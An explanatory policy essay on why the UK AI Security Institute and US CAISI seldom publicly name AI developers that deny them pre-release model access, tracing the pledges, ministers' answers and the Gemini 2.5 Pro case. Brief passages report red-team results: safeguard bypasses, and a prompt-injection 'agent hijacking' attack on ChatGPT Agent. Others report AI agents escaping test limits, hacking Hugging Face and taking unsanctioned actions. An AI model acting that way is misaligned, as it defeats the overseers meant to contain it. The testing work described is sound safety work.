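# Why government AI institutes rarely say publicly when developers deny them model access

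## The two institutes and what developers promised them

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They do much of this testing before a model goes on sale, which is possible only because the companies that build the models agree to it. When a company denies them access to a model, the institutes almost never tell the public. Whether they could fairly call that a broken promise depends on what the company had promised, and the promises are much looser than the ministers who announced them suggested.

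The UK government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a two-day meeting of governments and AI companies, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It grew out of a taskforce that had been hiring AI experts for some months. Emran Mian, a senior civil servant, told MPs the week after the launch that the institute had £100 million for that financial year and the next, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a government ministry. The government may be reorganising its departments, since the Commons committee that reported on AISI in November 2026 scrutinises a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. But AISI's website still placed the institute within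 DSIT on 30 November, when its directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI, and listed four early subjects for testing: misuse by criminals and terrorists, harm to society (bias, manipulation, effects on democracy), the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself elsewhere. Two years later Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, described the work as research on cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, and did not mention bias or democracy. The website Parallel Parliament republished her answer in *AI Security Institute* (2025).

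CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after the president's 2023 executive order on AI, and it took its present name in June 2025. Its emphasis has shifted towards national security. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and says one of its purposes is to understand clearly where the country stands in international AI competition. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models not yet released to the public.

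### No power to demand a model

Neither institute works like a drug or aviation regulator. The UK government wrote in AISI's founding paper that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one. A developer breaks no law by ignoring AISI's findings or never letting AISI produce any.

Ministers have had several chances to change this. In July 2025 an MP asked whether AISI would receive statutory powers, such as a legal right to demand access to a model. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, July 2025). Her answer covered how a bank or hospital uses AI, but not who may inspect a model before anyone uses it. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026,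 *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

In November, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) described an institute that still relied on developers' goodwill and would need legislation to change that. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published the next day, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps in British AI safety law. It warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release. In early December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed compulsory testing on television. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he said Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone.

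CAISI's access also depends on agreements. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST mentions no power to demand a model from a company that declines to sign one or that signs and later changes its mind.

### What access involves

An institute may receive one kind of access to a model without another. Matt Clifford, who represented the prime minister at the Bletchley summit, gave MPs the fullest early account of what Britain was asking for. He told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that governments should be able to test a model in whatever form the public would get it. If a company planned to offer a chatbot, testers needed the chatbot. If customers would be able to fine-tune the model, or train it further on their own data, testers had to be able to do the same, because a hostile customer could use fine-tuning to bring out something dangerous. If the company planned to publish the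 whole model for anyone to download, testers needed the whole model.

Clifford added that Britain was not asking for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Britain did have what Clifford called logging-free access, meaning the developer would not use the testers' inputs in any future version. This matters because a government's test questions about weapons can contain secret information.

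CAISI's practice in 2026 goes further. NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. If a tester asks the public version of a chatbot how to culture a pathogen, it will probably decline. The tester then learns only that the safeguard held against that question, not whether the model could answer without it. That ability matters if somebody later finds a way round the safeguard or steals the weights. With the safeguard removed, the tester can measure it directly.

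How long an institute has to test a model matters as much as which version it gets. According to Clifford, OpenAI finished GPT-4, the model then behind paid ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it. He expected later models to get less testing time because testing delays their release to customers. An institute that receives a model shortly before launch has to drop its slower experiments, and it may find problems too late for the developer to fix them.

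Access also includes technical detail that the developer does not publish, such as how the safeguards work or what its own tests showed. AISI's founding paper said that most evaluations took place inside the companies and that outsiders could not verify the results. An institute that gets the model without this detail must rediscover much of it in the time the developer allows.

Late or limited access can amount to a partial refusal. Suppose a developer gives an institute the public chatbot, with every safeguard on, four days before launch. The institute can run some questions through it, but it cannot find out much about hidden capabilities and is likely to underestimate the model. The UK government identified this danger in 2023 as a research problem for AISI. In effect, the developer has refused all the tests that more time or a different version would have allowed, yet it can truthfully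 say that a government institute tested its model before release. If the developer had refused access outright, outsiders might have noticed that no testing took place, but they cannot easily distinguish four days with a chatbot from four weeks with a model without safeguards.

The amount of access considered enough has also changed over time. A company today could meet the standard Clifford described in 2023 and still give less access than CAISI often receives.

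### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The best-known testing pledge comes from the second day of the Bletchley summit. In his closing speech, Rishi Sunak said that governments and AI companies had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". In the accompanying press release, the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, he called the testing agreement historic. A week later, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Commons that the government had secured "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

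The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of about two pages, is the source of these claims. It names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, along with ten countries and the European Union. According to the statement, these participants "recognised the importance of bringing together governments and actors developing AI" to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. They also "acknowledged" a number of responsibilities and "expressed the shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice.

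The closest thing to a rule in the statement is that tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". This appears in a paragraph about governments' responsibilities, and nothing in it obliges a company to supply a model. The same paragraph gives each government a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies on the list are American, so this wording gives the US government the clearest role for their models. Another clause preserves the responsibilities of governments in countries where a model is only deployed, which gives Britain a limited role. The statement also includes Britain's commitment that AISI would be ready to assess the next generation of models, including those due out in 2024, but the word "access" does not appear anywhere in the text.

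Six days after the summit, Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) had signed up and had agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release. When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to give full access, Clifford cited the day-two statement as proof that they would provide enough access for pre-deployment testing of extreme national-security risks, but the statement contains no such undertaking.

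The promise may exist somewhere else. Clifford also told the MPs that the three leading developers had agreed over the summer to give model access to the taskforce that became AISI, and that officials were still negotiating the access agreements, which he called very complex. Sunak's phrase about deepening existing access fits that account. So the ministers may have been describing real promises, made in conversation or in unpublished drafts, that the public statement barely reflects. But those promises would cover only three of the nine companies, and the access agreements were unfinished. In their remarks for the press release, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he was excited to see the institute launched, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he looked forward to partnering closely with it, but neither offered it access to a model.

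The ministers' version became the common one. In May 2024 the chair of the same Commons committee described Bletchley as an agreement that "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", in a statement republished by Wired-Gov, a site that carries official announcements. When a press report that year suggested that several companies had not given AISI their models before release, many people concluded that the companies had broken their word. Critics of that conclusion reread the Bletchley statement and found no clear promise by any named company to submit future models.

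They concluded from this that if people condemn companies for breaking commitments they never made, companies have less reason to keep the ones they did make. Others answered that the companies must have known that officials believed a commitment existed, and that staying quiet while the belief spread was a fault, though a lesser one than breaking a promise. The reply was that nobody has a duty to correct every false account of what they said, and that it is a lot to ask a company to publicly contradict a prime minister during a negotiation.

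The critics are right about the text, but the companies' silence seems to count against them more than the critics allowed. The prime minister made the claim at the summit, in a speech that referred to the companies "here today", and a secretary of state repeated it to Parliament. A company that did not intend to submit its models had every opportunity to say so.

### Seoul and the American agreements

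Sixteen companies signed a longer document at a second summit in Seoul, six months after Bletchley, and others had added their names by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This time the companies committed to assess the risks of their models at every stage, including, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also committed to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

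*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) also quotes a passage on openness. Companies are to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". For OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, the home government is again the American one. AISI could be a trusted actor, but only if the company decides to treat it as one. In a press notice issued during the summit, the UK government did say that AI safety institutes would have a role advising companies on the point at which a risk becomes unmanageable, but an institute can give such advice without access to a model.

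The American agreements are more definite than the Bletchley statement because they identify who gives access, who receives it and roughly when. In August 2024 the US institute signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each one sets up a framework for the institute to receive "access to major new models from each company" before and after release. The announcement does not define a major new model or mention a minimum period for testing. The memoranda are also not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Britain has an indirect role, because the US institute planned to work with AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

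In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated its two earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST states that CAISI "will conduct pre-deployment evaluations" under the new agreements, but again does not specify which models it will evaluate or for how long. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions Amazon, Inflection, Meta or Mistral, which are all on the Bletchley list.

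### Why a breach is hard to declare

To accuse a company of breaking a testing pledge, an official needs to show which company promised which model to whom, by what date and in what form. Suppose an American developer gives CAISI a new model a month before launch and gives it to AISI the day after launch. AISI has missed the whole period in which its findings could have changed the release. But the developer has collaborated with a government on testing before deployment, which is about the most that the Bletchley statement can be read to commit it to, and it has dealt with its home government, as the Seoul text invites it to. AISI can't enforce the developer's memorandum with the Americans. Unless AISI has its own access agreement that covers the case, with confidentiality terms that allow AISI to cite it, it has no text to quote in support of a complaint.

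CAISI would have a stronger case if the developer had passed it over instead. Even then, the company could reply that the release was an update to an old model and so not a "major new" one, or that it had offered a version CAISI thought inadequate. NIST's public account of the agreements doesn't settle either point.

The people who made the Bletchley claims knew that the pledge was not binding. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee of the companies: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The next day Labour's Matt Rodda asked Donelan in the Commons what would happen if a company stopped cooperating and whether any mechanism existed to prevent that. According to Parallel Parliament, Donelan replied that the agreement was monumental and that ministers needed to understand the risks better before they legislated, but named no mechanism. If an official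 then accused a company of breach, the company could publish the Bletchley statement and ask where the promise was, which would embarrass the government at least as much as the company.

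## What officials have said when asked who refused

In April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models and had not let AISI test them first. It cited four unnamed people close to the matter. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without letting AISI test them beforehand. According to AI Safety Newsletter, which summarised Politico's report, only Google DeepMind had given AISI pre-deployment access.

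Two executives spoke to Politico under their own names. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said AI companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said Anthropic was working with AISI on how governments might do it.

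Neither executive said his company had refused anything, but their remarks fit Politico's account. Clegg was explaining why Meta put another government's institute first, which the Bletchley statement arguably allowed. Jack Clark was describing something Anthropic and AISI had yet to work out. For OpenAI, the evidence came mainly from the four unnamed people.

A commenter on an online AI safety forum said they had heard privately, from people at AISI and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, that the Politico report was very wrong. According to these people, Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models before release, but they could not say much more because information about unreleased models was secret. This second-hand account is impossible to check and seems weaker evidence than a news report with four sources and on-the-record remarks from two of the companies. Both accounts could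 still be partly true. A developer might have shared an early version of a model, or begun sharing after Politico's sources last looked, and people inside the same institute might disagree about whether a limited trial counts as access.

Earlier that month, the government had passed up a chance to settle the matter. On 17 April Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, told Michelle Donelan in the Commons that developers were about to release more sophisticated models. He asked her whether AISI had had access to them, "as was agreed at Bletchley Park", and whether developers had changed their models when AISI asked.

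According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Donelan said that AISI was the first institute in the world to test models both before and after deployment, in line with the Bletchley agreement. She would not discuss which models it was testing, calling this "highly commercially sensitive information". She said the government expected "relevant action" where AISI found risks, but not whether any developer had taken it.

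Greg Clark had asked whether the access had arrived, not for a list of models. A plain "yes" would have disclosed little except that the companies were doing what ministers had already said they would do. Donelan's answer suggested that the agreement was working but did not confirm that AISI had received any of the models in question.

The silence may also have hurt companies that cooperated. If the forum commenter was right, at least one developer was publicly accused of breaking its word even though it had shared a model, and AISI staff who knew the accusation was false felt unable to say so. The developer could have defended itself only by discussing a model it had not yet announced.

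### The committee's request and the government's reply

Greg Clark's committee had particular reason to follow up because Donelan had made the Bletchley claim to its members in person in late 2023, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament. In its final report on the governance of AI, published in May 2024, the committee asked the government to account for that agreement.

Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the request. The MPs asked which models AISI had tested before deployment, how it had tested them and what it had found. They also asked whether developers had changed their models as a result, whether any had declined to make changes that AISI requested, and which models AISI had been unable to access and why. If any developer had refused access, the MPs said, the government should "name them and detail their justification".

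The committee chose its words more carefully than its chair had in the Commons. It referred to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley, and it asked separately about models AISI could not get and developers that had refused access. AISI might, for instance, have missed a model because lawyers had not finished an access agreement. The government could therefore have listed the gaps in AISI's testing without accusing anyone of bad faith.

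Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had carried out pre-deployment tests on all the models that companies had agreed to provide. The department did not respond.

Readers could not find the answer in AISI's own publications from the period either. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, published in May 2024, announced its first technical results. These came from an April exercise on models that were already public, so AISI needed no pre-deployment access. In February, techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, had told its members that AISI would publish selected portions of its results, withhold anything proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. That policy covers the results of completed tests but does not settle what AISI should disclose when a developer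 prevents a test.

The ministers who replied to the committee took office after Labour won the July 2024 general election, and they had made none of the Bletchley claims. They could have admitted that some developers had fallen short, which would have embarrassed their predecessors rather than them. Parliament's record of the reply, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), dates its publication to 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the request.

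According to a summary of the exchange in *Governance of AI* by Tom Whittaker, a lawyer at Burges Salmon, the government answered that AISI continued to work with multiple developers and with institutes abroad, but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. In Whittaker's summary, the government neither names a developer that refused access nor says that none did.

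*Governance of AI*, a summary by another law firm, Wiggin, adds that the government reported continuing work on securing access agreements with developers of the most advanced models, for testing both before and after deployment. This suggests that, fourteen months after Bletchley, AISI still lacked the agreements it wanted with at least some developers. This doesn't show that any developer had refused access, and the government may have been trying to widen existing agreements. But it seems to be the closest the government's reply came to admitting that access was incomplete.

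The government also promised a law that would establish AISI as a statutory body instead of leaving it as part of a department. According to Whittaker, the stated purpose was to strengthen AISI's role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. Wiggin reports that ministers planned to consult on binding requirements for the handful of companies building the most powerful systems. Those requirements might have included a duty to supply models for testing, but giving AISI a legal basis would not have created that duty.

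### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented case of AISI missing a pre-release test became public because the developer admitted it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a system card and said the model beat its rivals on standard tests. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini to evaluate. When asked whether AISI or the American institute had received this one, a spokesperson did not address the question, but said the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations.

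*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the rapid development of advanced AI, sets out what Google disclosed over the next three months. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained the missing safety report by calling the release "experimental". On 16 April the company published a report that did not mention outside testers. On 28 April it added a reference to external testers but did not name them. In later technical reports, up to June, it still did not say whether any government had taken part.

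PauseAI has an interest in presenting these events as a scandal, but its dates largely match those in the press. The dates also matter because Google and other companies had promised at Seoul to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company that had not involved AISI could have kept that promise by saying so.

In July DSIT, which could check with its own institute, received a parliamentary question about what the government was doing to make sure that companies honoured their Seoul commitments. In DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Feryal Clark replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI had ongoing discussions with all major developers. Another question was about the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

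Her answer to the question about Google, published as DSIT's *Google* (2025) on the same day, repeated the general answer almost word for word, including the typing error "will all major developers" (for "with"). She named Google DeepMind among the companies in discussions with AISI and welcomed a safety framework that Google had recently published. She did not assess Google's compliance or say whether, or when, AISI had received the model.

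On 29 August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the campaign's website now lists 63, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses the company of "a troubling breach of trust". It asks the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each release and give the dates of their tests.

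Google then answered the question it had avoided in April, though only partly at first. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Google's models undergo rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. Without that detail, readers would probably assume that AISI had tested the model before its release.

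Neither Nolan nor TIME quotes AISI on when it received the model it was supposed to test, whether it had asked for it sooner, or whether it considered Google's timing a breach. Both articles therefore rely entirely on Google's account of AISI's access.

This was a delay, and the evidence does not show that Google turned down a request from AISI. Google might also argue that AISI received the model before the general release of its final version, because Google had called the March version experimental. The signatories rejected that argument, and they seem right. According to TIME, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days of the release. By then AISI could no longer find a danger before the public had access to the model.

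It is less clear whether the delay broke a promise. The Seoul commitment on outside evaluations was so loose that Google could release a model before AISI had tested it and still claim to have kept its word. The stronger complaint is that Google took five months to explain publicly how a government had been involved. PauseAI similarly accuses Google of violating the spirit of the commitment on testing and the letter of the commitment on disclosure. Others replied that the commitments set no deadline for publishing safety information, and that Meta and xAI had worse records. Google said it was keeping all its public commitments.

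### "A running commentary"

In DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 28 October, Kanishka Narayan, who had become AI minister the month before, said that AISI had tested over 30 models from leading companies since its creation. He was replying to an MP who had asked the government to assess how compulsory pre-deployment testing would affect the level of risk to the public. The question did not ask about refusals, so it would be unfair to call his answer evasive.

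The public can still learn little about access from the number. It covers tests both before and after deployment, so a model that a developer shared after release would presumably count the same as one AISI received a month before release. Gemini 2.5 Pro might be among the 30. The answer also does not include how many models AISI wanted to test but could not, so nobody outside government can work out how often developers agree to give access.

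In January 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether AISI had received access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their public release, equivalent to the pre-deployment access Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan could have answered yes or no for each company.

In a reply published on 14 January as DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested or those it has access to, citing "commercial and security sensitivities". Within those limits, AISI aimed to publish its results where possible.

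This answer withholds more than Donelan's did in 2024. Donelan declined to say which models AISI was testing, and cited only commercial sensitivity. Narayan also declined to say which developers had given access, and he cited security as well as commercial sensitivity. Greg Clark had asked Donelan about models that developers were about to release, when even confirming that a model existed might reveal a company's plans. The 2026 question was about models the public could already use. Commercial secrecy or security may or may not justify silence about those models, but the need to keep an unreleased product secret cannot fully explain it.

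Narayan did not confirm the access to Gemini 3 either, although the question treated it as established. If ministers confirmed every case of access and declined to comment only when a developer had refused, an MP could work out which developers had refused. Because ministers also withhold comment on a company that has cooperated, an MP cannot infer from their silence that Meta or xAI refused.

Six weeks later, Narayan spoke more openly about access in general before the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked whether the government still planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan described AISI as "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment". The minister had seen no reason to think that AISI's institutional design needed reform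 to improve that access, but would keep the question under review.

The government had just refused to tell Parliament which companies gave AISI access, and it was now citing that access as a reason to leave aside a legal change it had promised thirteen months earlier. Narayan may well be right that AISI has the best access of any institute. It is larger and better funded than its American counterpart, and it has seen important models before their release. But an institute with the best access could still miss several major releases a year, and MPs could not check how many AISI had missed.

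In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments for AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan's answer, DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the total as over 30 models, the same figure as six months before. Unless AISI had tested very few models in the meantime, the government was reusing an old number. This time the minister named some of the developers, saying the models came from companies "including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic". Meta and xAI were not named, but the word "including" means the list may be incomplete.

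In September, Onwurah wrote to Narayan as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked how confident the government was that developers were testing their models thoroughly before release, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She did not repeat the committee's 2024 request for the names of developers that had refused AISI access.

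### What CAISI publishes

The American evidence is more limited. The British answers are useful because a minister had to reply to a direct question on a known date. NIST's May 2026 announcement, the source of CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations, was not a reply to a question, so it can show what CAISI chooses to make public but not how its officials respond when asked about a refusal.

The total has the same weakness as AISI's, because NIST counts pre-release evaluations together with post-release assessments and other research. CAISI has a good reason not to list all the models, since a full list would reveal unannounced products, but that reason doesn't apply to models already on sale. CAISI publishes results for some models, but readers cannot tell from these results which tests a developer prevented.

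NIST's announcements name the five companies that have signed agreements, but not any company that CAISI approached without success. Meta is not among the five, but the announcements don't show whether it declined, was still negotiating or had never received an offer.

The same problem arises on the American side with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nolan and Kahn had asked Google about both institutes. Google did not answer until August 2025, when it told TIME about AISI and several private testers. TIME's article does not mention the American institute. Google DeepMind signed its agreement with CAISI in May 2026, more than a year after the model's release, so the American institute may have had no written claim to test it. If the institute asked for access informally, neither Google's statements nor NIST's announcement includes the answer it got.

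### Totals, named tests and refusals

Both institutes, or their parent bodies, readily publish totals. A total suggests that an institute is active, and developers are unlikely to object to it because it doesn't identify any model. Ministers can also repeat it when asked about other subjects, as Narayan did twice.

Individual tests become public when the institute and the developer both have reason to announce them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. AISI released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.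 Publishing the findings let Anthropic point to an outside check on an alarming product and let AISI show that it had access no other foreign government had.

AISI is also willing to disclose findings that embarrass developers that have given it access. The New York Times reported that its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The newspaper also noted that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. AISI therefore discloses selectively even when it has access.

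In the British exchanges between April 2024 and April 2026, no minister named a developer that had refused access or said that no developer had. Public knowledge of missed tests has come from Politico's unnamed sources, Google's answer to a journalist and, in the autumn of 2026, press coverage such as *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

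## How dependence on voluntary access discourages naming refusers

One explanation for the silence is that the institutes depend on developers' continued cooperation. Each institute will need access to future models, which developers can legally refuse. If an institute publicly names a developer that refused, the developer may refuse again, and the publicity will usually come too late to get the first model tested before release. The institute therefore keeps quiet about the refusal to protect its chances of testing later models. A factory inspector with a legal right of entry, by contrast, can report an obstructive owner without losing access.

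CAISI is in a similar position. The Next Web points out that CAISI's arrangement with developers works only while they prefer it to legislation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) would lose a great deal if developers withdrew access to their models. On its website, it lists pre-deployment access among its main resources, alongside £66 million a year in funding and priority use of publicly funded supercomputers. Access probably also helps it recruit. According to The New York Times, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and an institute that could study only public models would have less to offer them.

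The institute also suffers most of the harm from naming a developer, while other people get most of the benefit. Customers and MPs would learn something useful from a published refusal, but AISI's staff already know about the refusal. Officials who considered only their own institute's interests would stay silent more often than the public would want.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much the argument depends on the developer's reaction. Suppose a developer has refused a test and the institute must decide whether to say so. Naming the developer has a one-off public benefit, B, and each future test is worth V. The developer agrees to each later test with probability p if the institute stays silent, or q if the institute names it. The institute multiplies the value of a future test by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1, for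 each release it has to wait.

Naming costs the institute (p − q)V, on average, at each later release. The next release counts for d of its full value, the one after that for d², and so on, and these weights add up to d/(1 − d). Naming therefore pays only if

B > d(p − q)V / (1 − d).

Suppose an institute has an 80% chance of access to each future model if it stays silent about a refusal (p = 0.8), and a 60% chance if it names the developer (q = 0.6). Suppose it also counts the next test as worth 0.9 of a test today, and each later test as worth 0.9 of the one before (d = 0.9, V = 1). The weights on future tests add up to 9 and the chance of access falls by 0.2, so the institute would have to believe that publicising one refusal does more good (B) than 1.8 complete tests. Officials who believed these numbers could reasonably stay silent.

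If the developer's resentment fades and naming reduces access for only the next three releases, the loss falls to about half a test. The loss would be the same if ministers expected Parliament to give AISI a right to demand models after those three releases, because AISI would then no longer need the developer's goodwill. If naming ended access altogether, the loss would rise to 7.2 tests.

A developer that rarely grants access has little to withdraw if an institute names it. When a developer agrees to only one requested test in ten, the institute can lose only that one in ten, even if all cooperation ends. If fear of losing access explains why institutes stay silent, they should be most willing to name the developers that cooperate least, yet British ministers have not named any developer.

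This has two possible explanations within the model. Institutes may hope that an uncooperative developer will change its mind, as Microsoft and xAI may have done when they signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. They may also worry about how other developers would react. If naming one company made three others each 5 percentage points less likely to agree to a test, the institute would lose another 1.35 tests on average.

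The result reverses if naming makes developers more cooperative. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, the right-hand side of the formula becomes −1.8, so naming would be worthwhile even if the public gained nothing from the information. This could happen if a developer disliked bad publicity more than it disliked testing.

The model also treats each refusal as a separate decision, which may be its most serious weakness. An institute that decides case by case may find a good reason for silence every time, and developers will learn that they can refuse without embarrassment. If the institute announced in advance that it would publish every refusal, some developers might agree to tests they would otherwise refuse, but others might decline to sign an access agreement on those terms.

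### Whether criticism costs access

The argument assumes that q is lower than p, but the evidence for this is thin. The developers that Politico's report embarrassed in April 2024 did not cut AISI off in response. *Safety first?* (2024), written the following month by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, concluded that voluntary agreements were "fraying". But by January 2025, AISI had tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Both companies said so in the documents they published with the models.

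Google's case is similar, in that the parliamentarians' letter criticising it over Gemini 2.5 Pro did not end its relationship with AISI. Less than four months after the letter, Google DeepMind signed DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which says the company will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum doesn't say that AISI will get this access before release, and Google may have agreed to it for reasons unrelated to the letter.

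In both cases the criticism came from journalists or politicians. A company might forgive AISI for a newspaper story that AISI did not write but still resent an official accusation. Neither institute is known to have publicly accused a developer of refusing access, so nobody has seen how a developer would react.

AISI does publish findings that embarrass developers, which is the closest thing to a test of the assumption that naming refusers would put access at risk. TIME reports that British and American testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards on a version of Claude, and Anthropic still gave both institutes access the following year. However, a company might react more strongly to an accusation that it broke its word, because that is harder to repair than a weak safeguard, which it can fix and take credit for fixing.

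In tests in July 2026, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from pre-release testing weeks after AISI reported these actions, and the Cabinet Office responded only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with the company. The timing alone does not show that Anthropic was retaliating, but the mild response fits the idea that the government was protecting future access.

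### What developers gain from being tested

Developers would also lose something if testing stopped. The best evidence comes from 2025, when both institutes spent months attacking OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards with the companies' help.

In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer and use websites for its user. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites.

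CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made these flaws useless to an attacker. (This is OpenAI's account; CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the mistake to OpenAI's engineers.) The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

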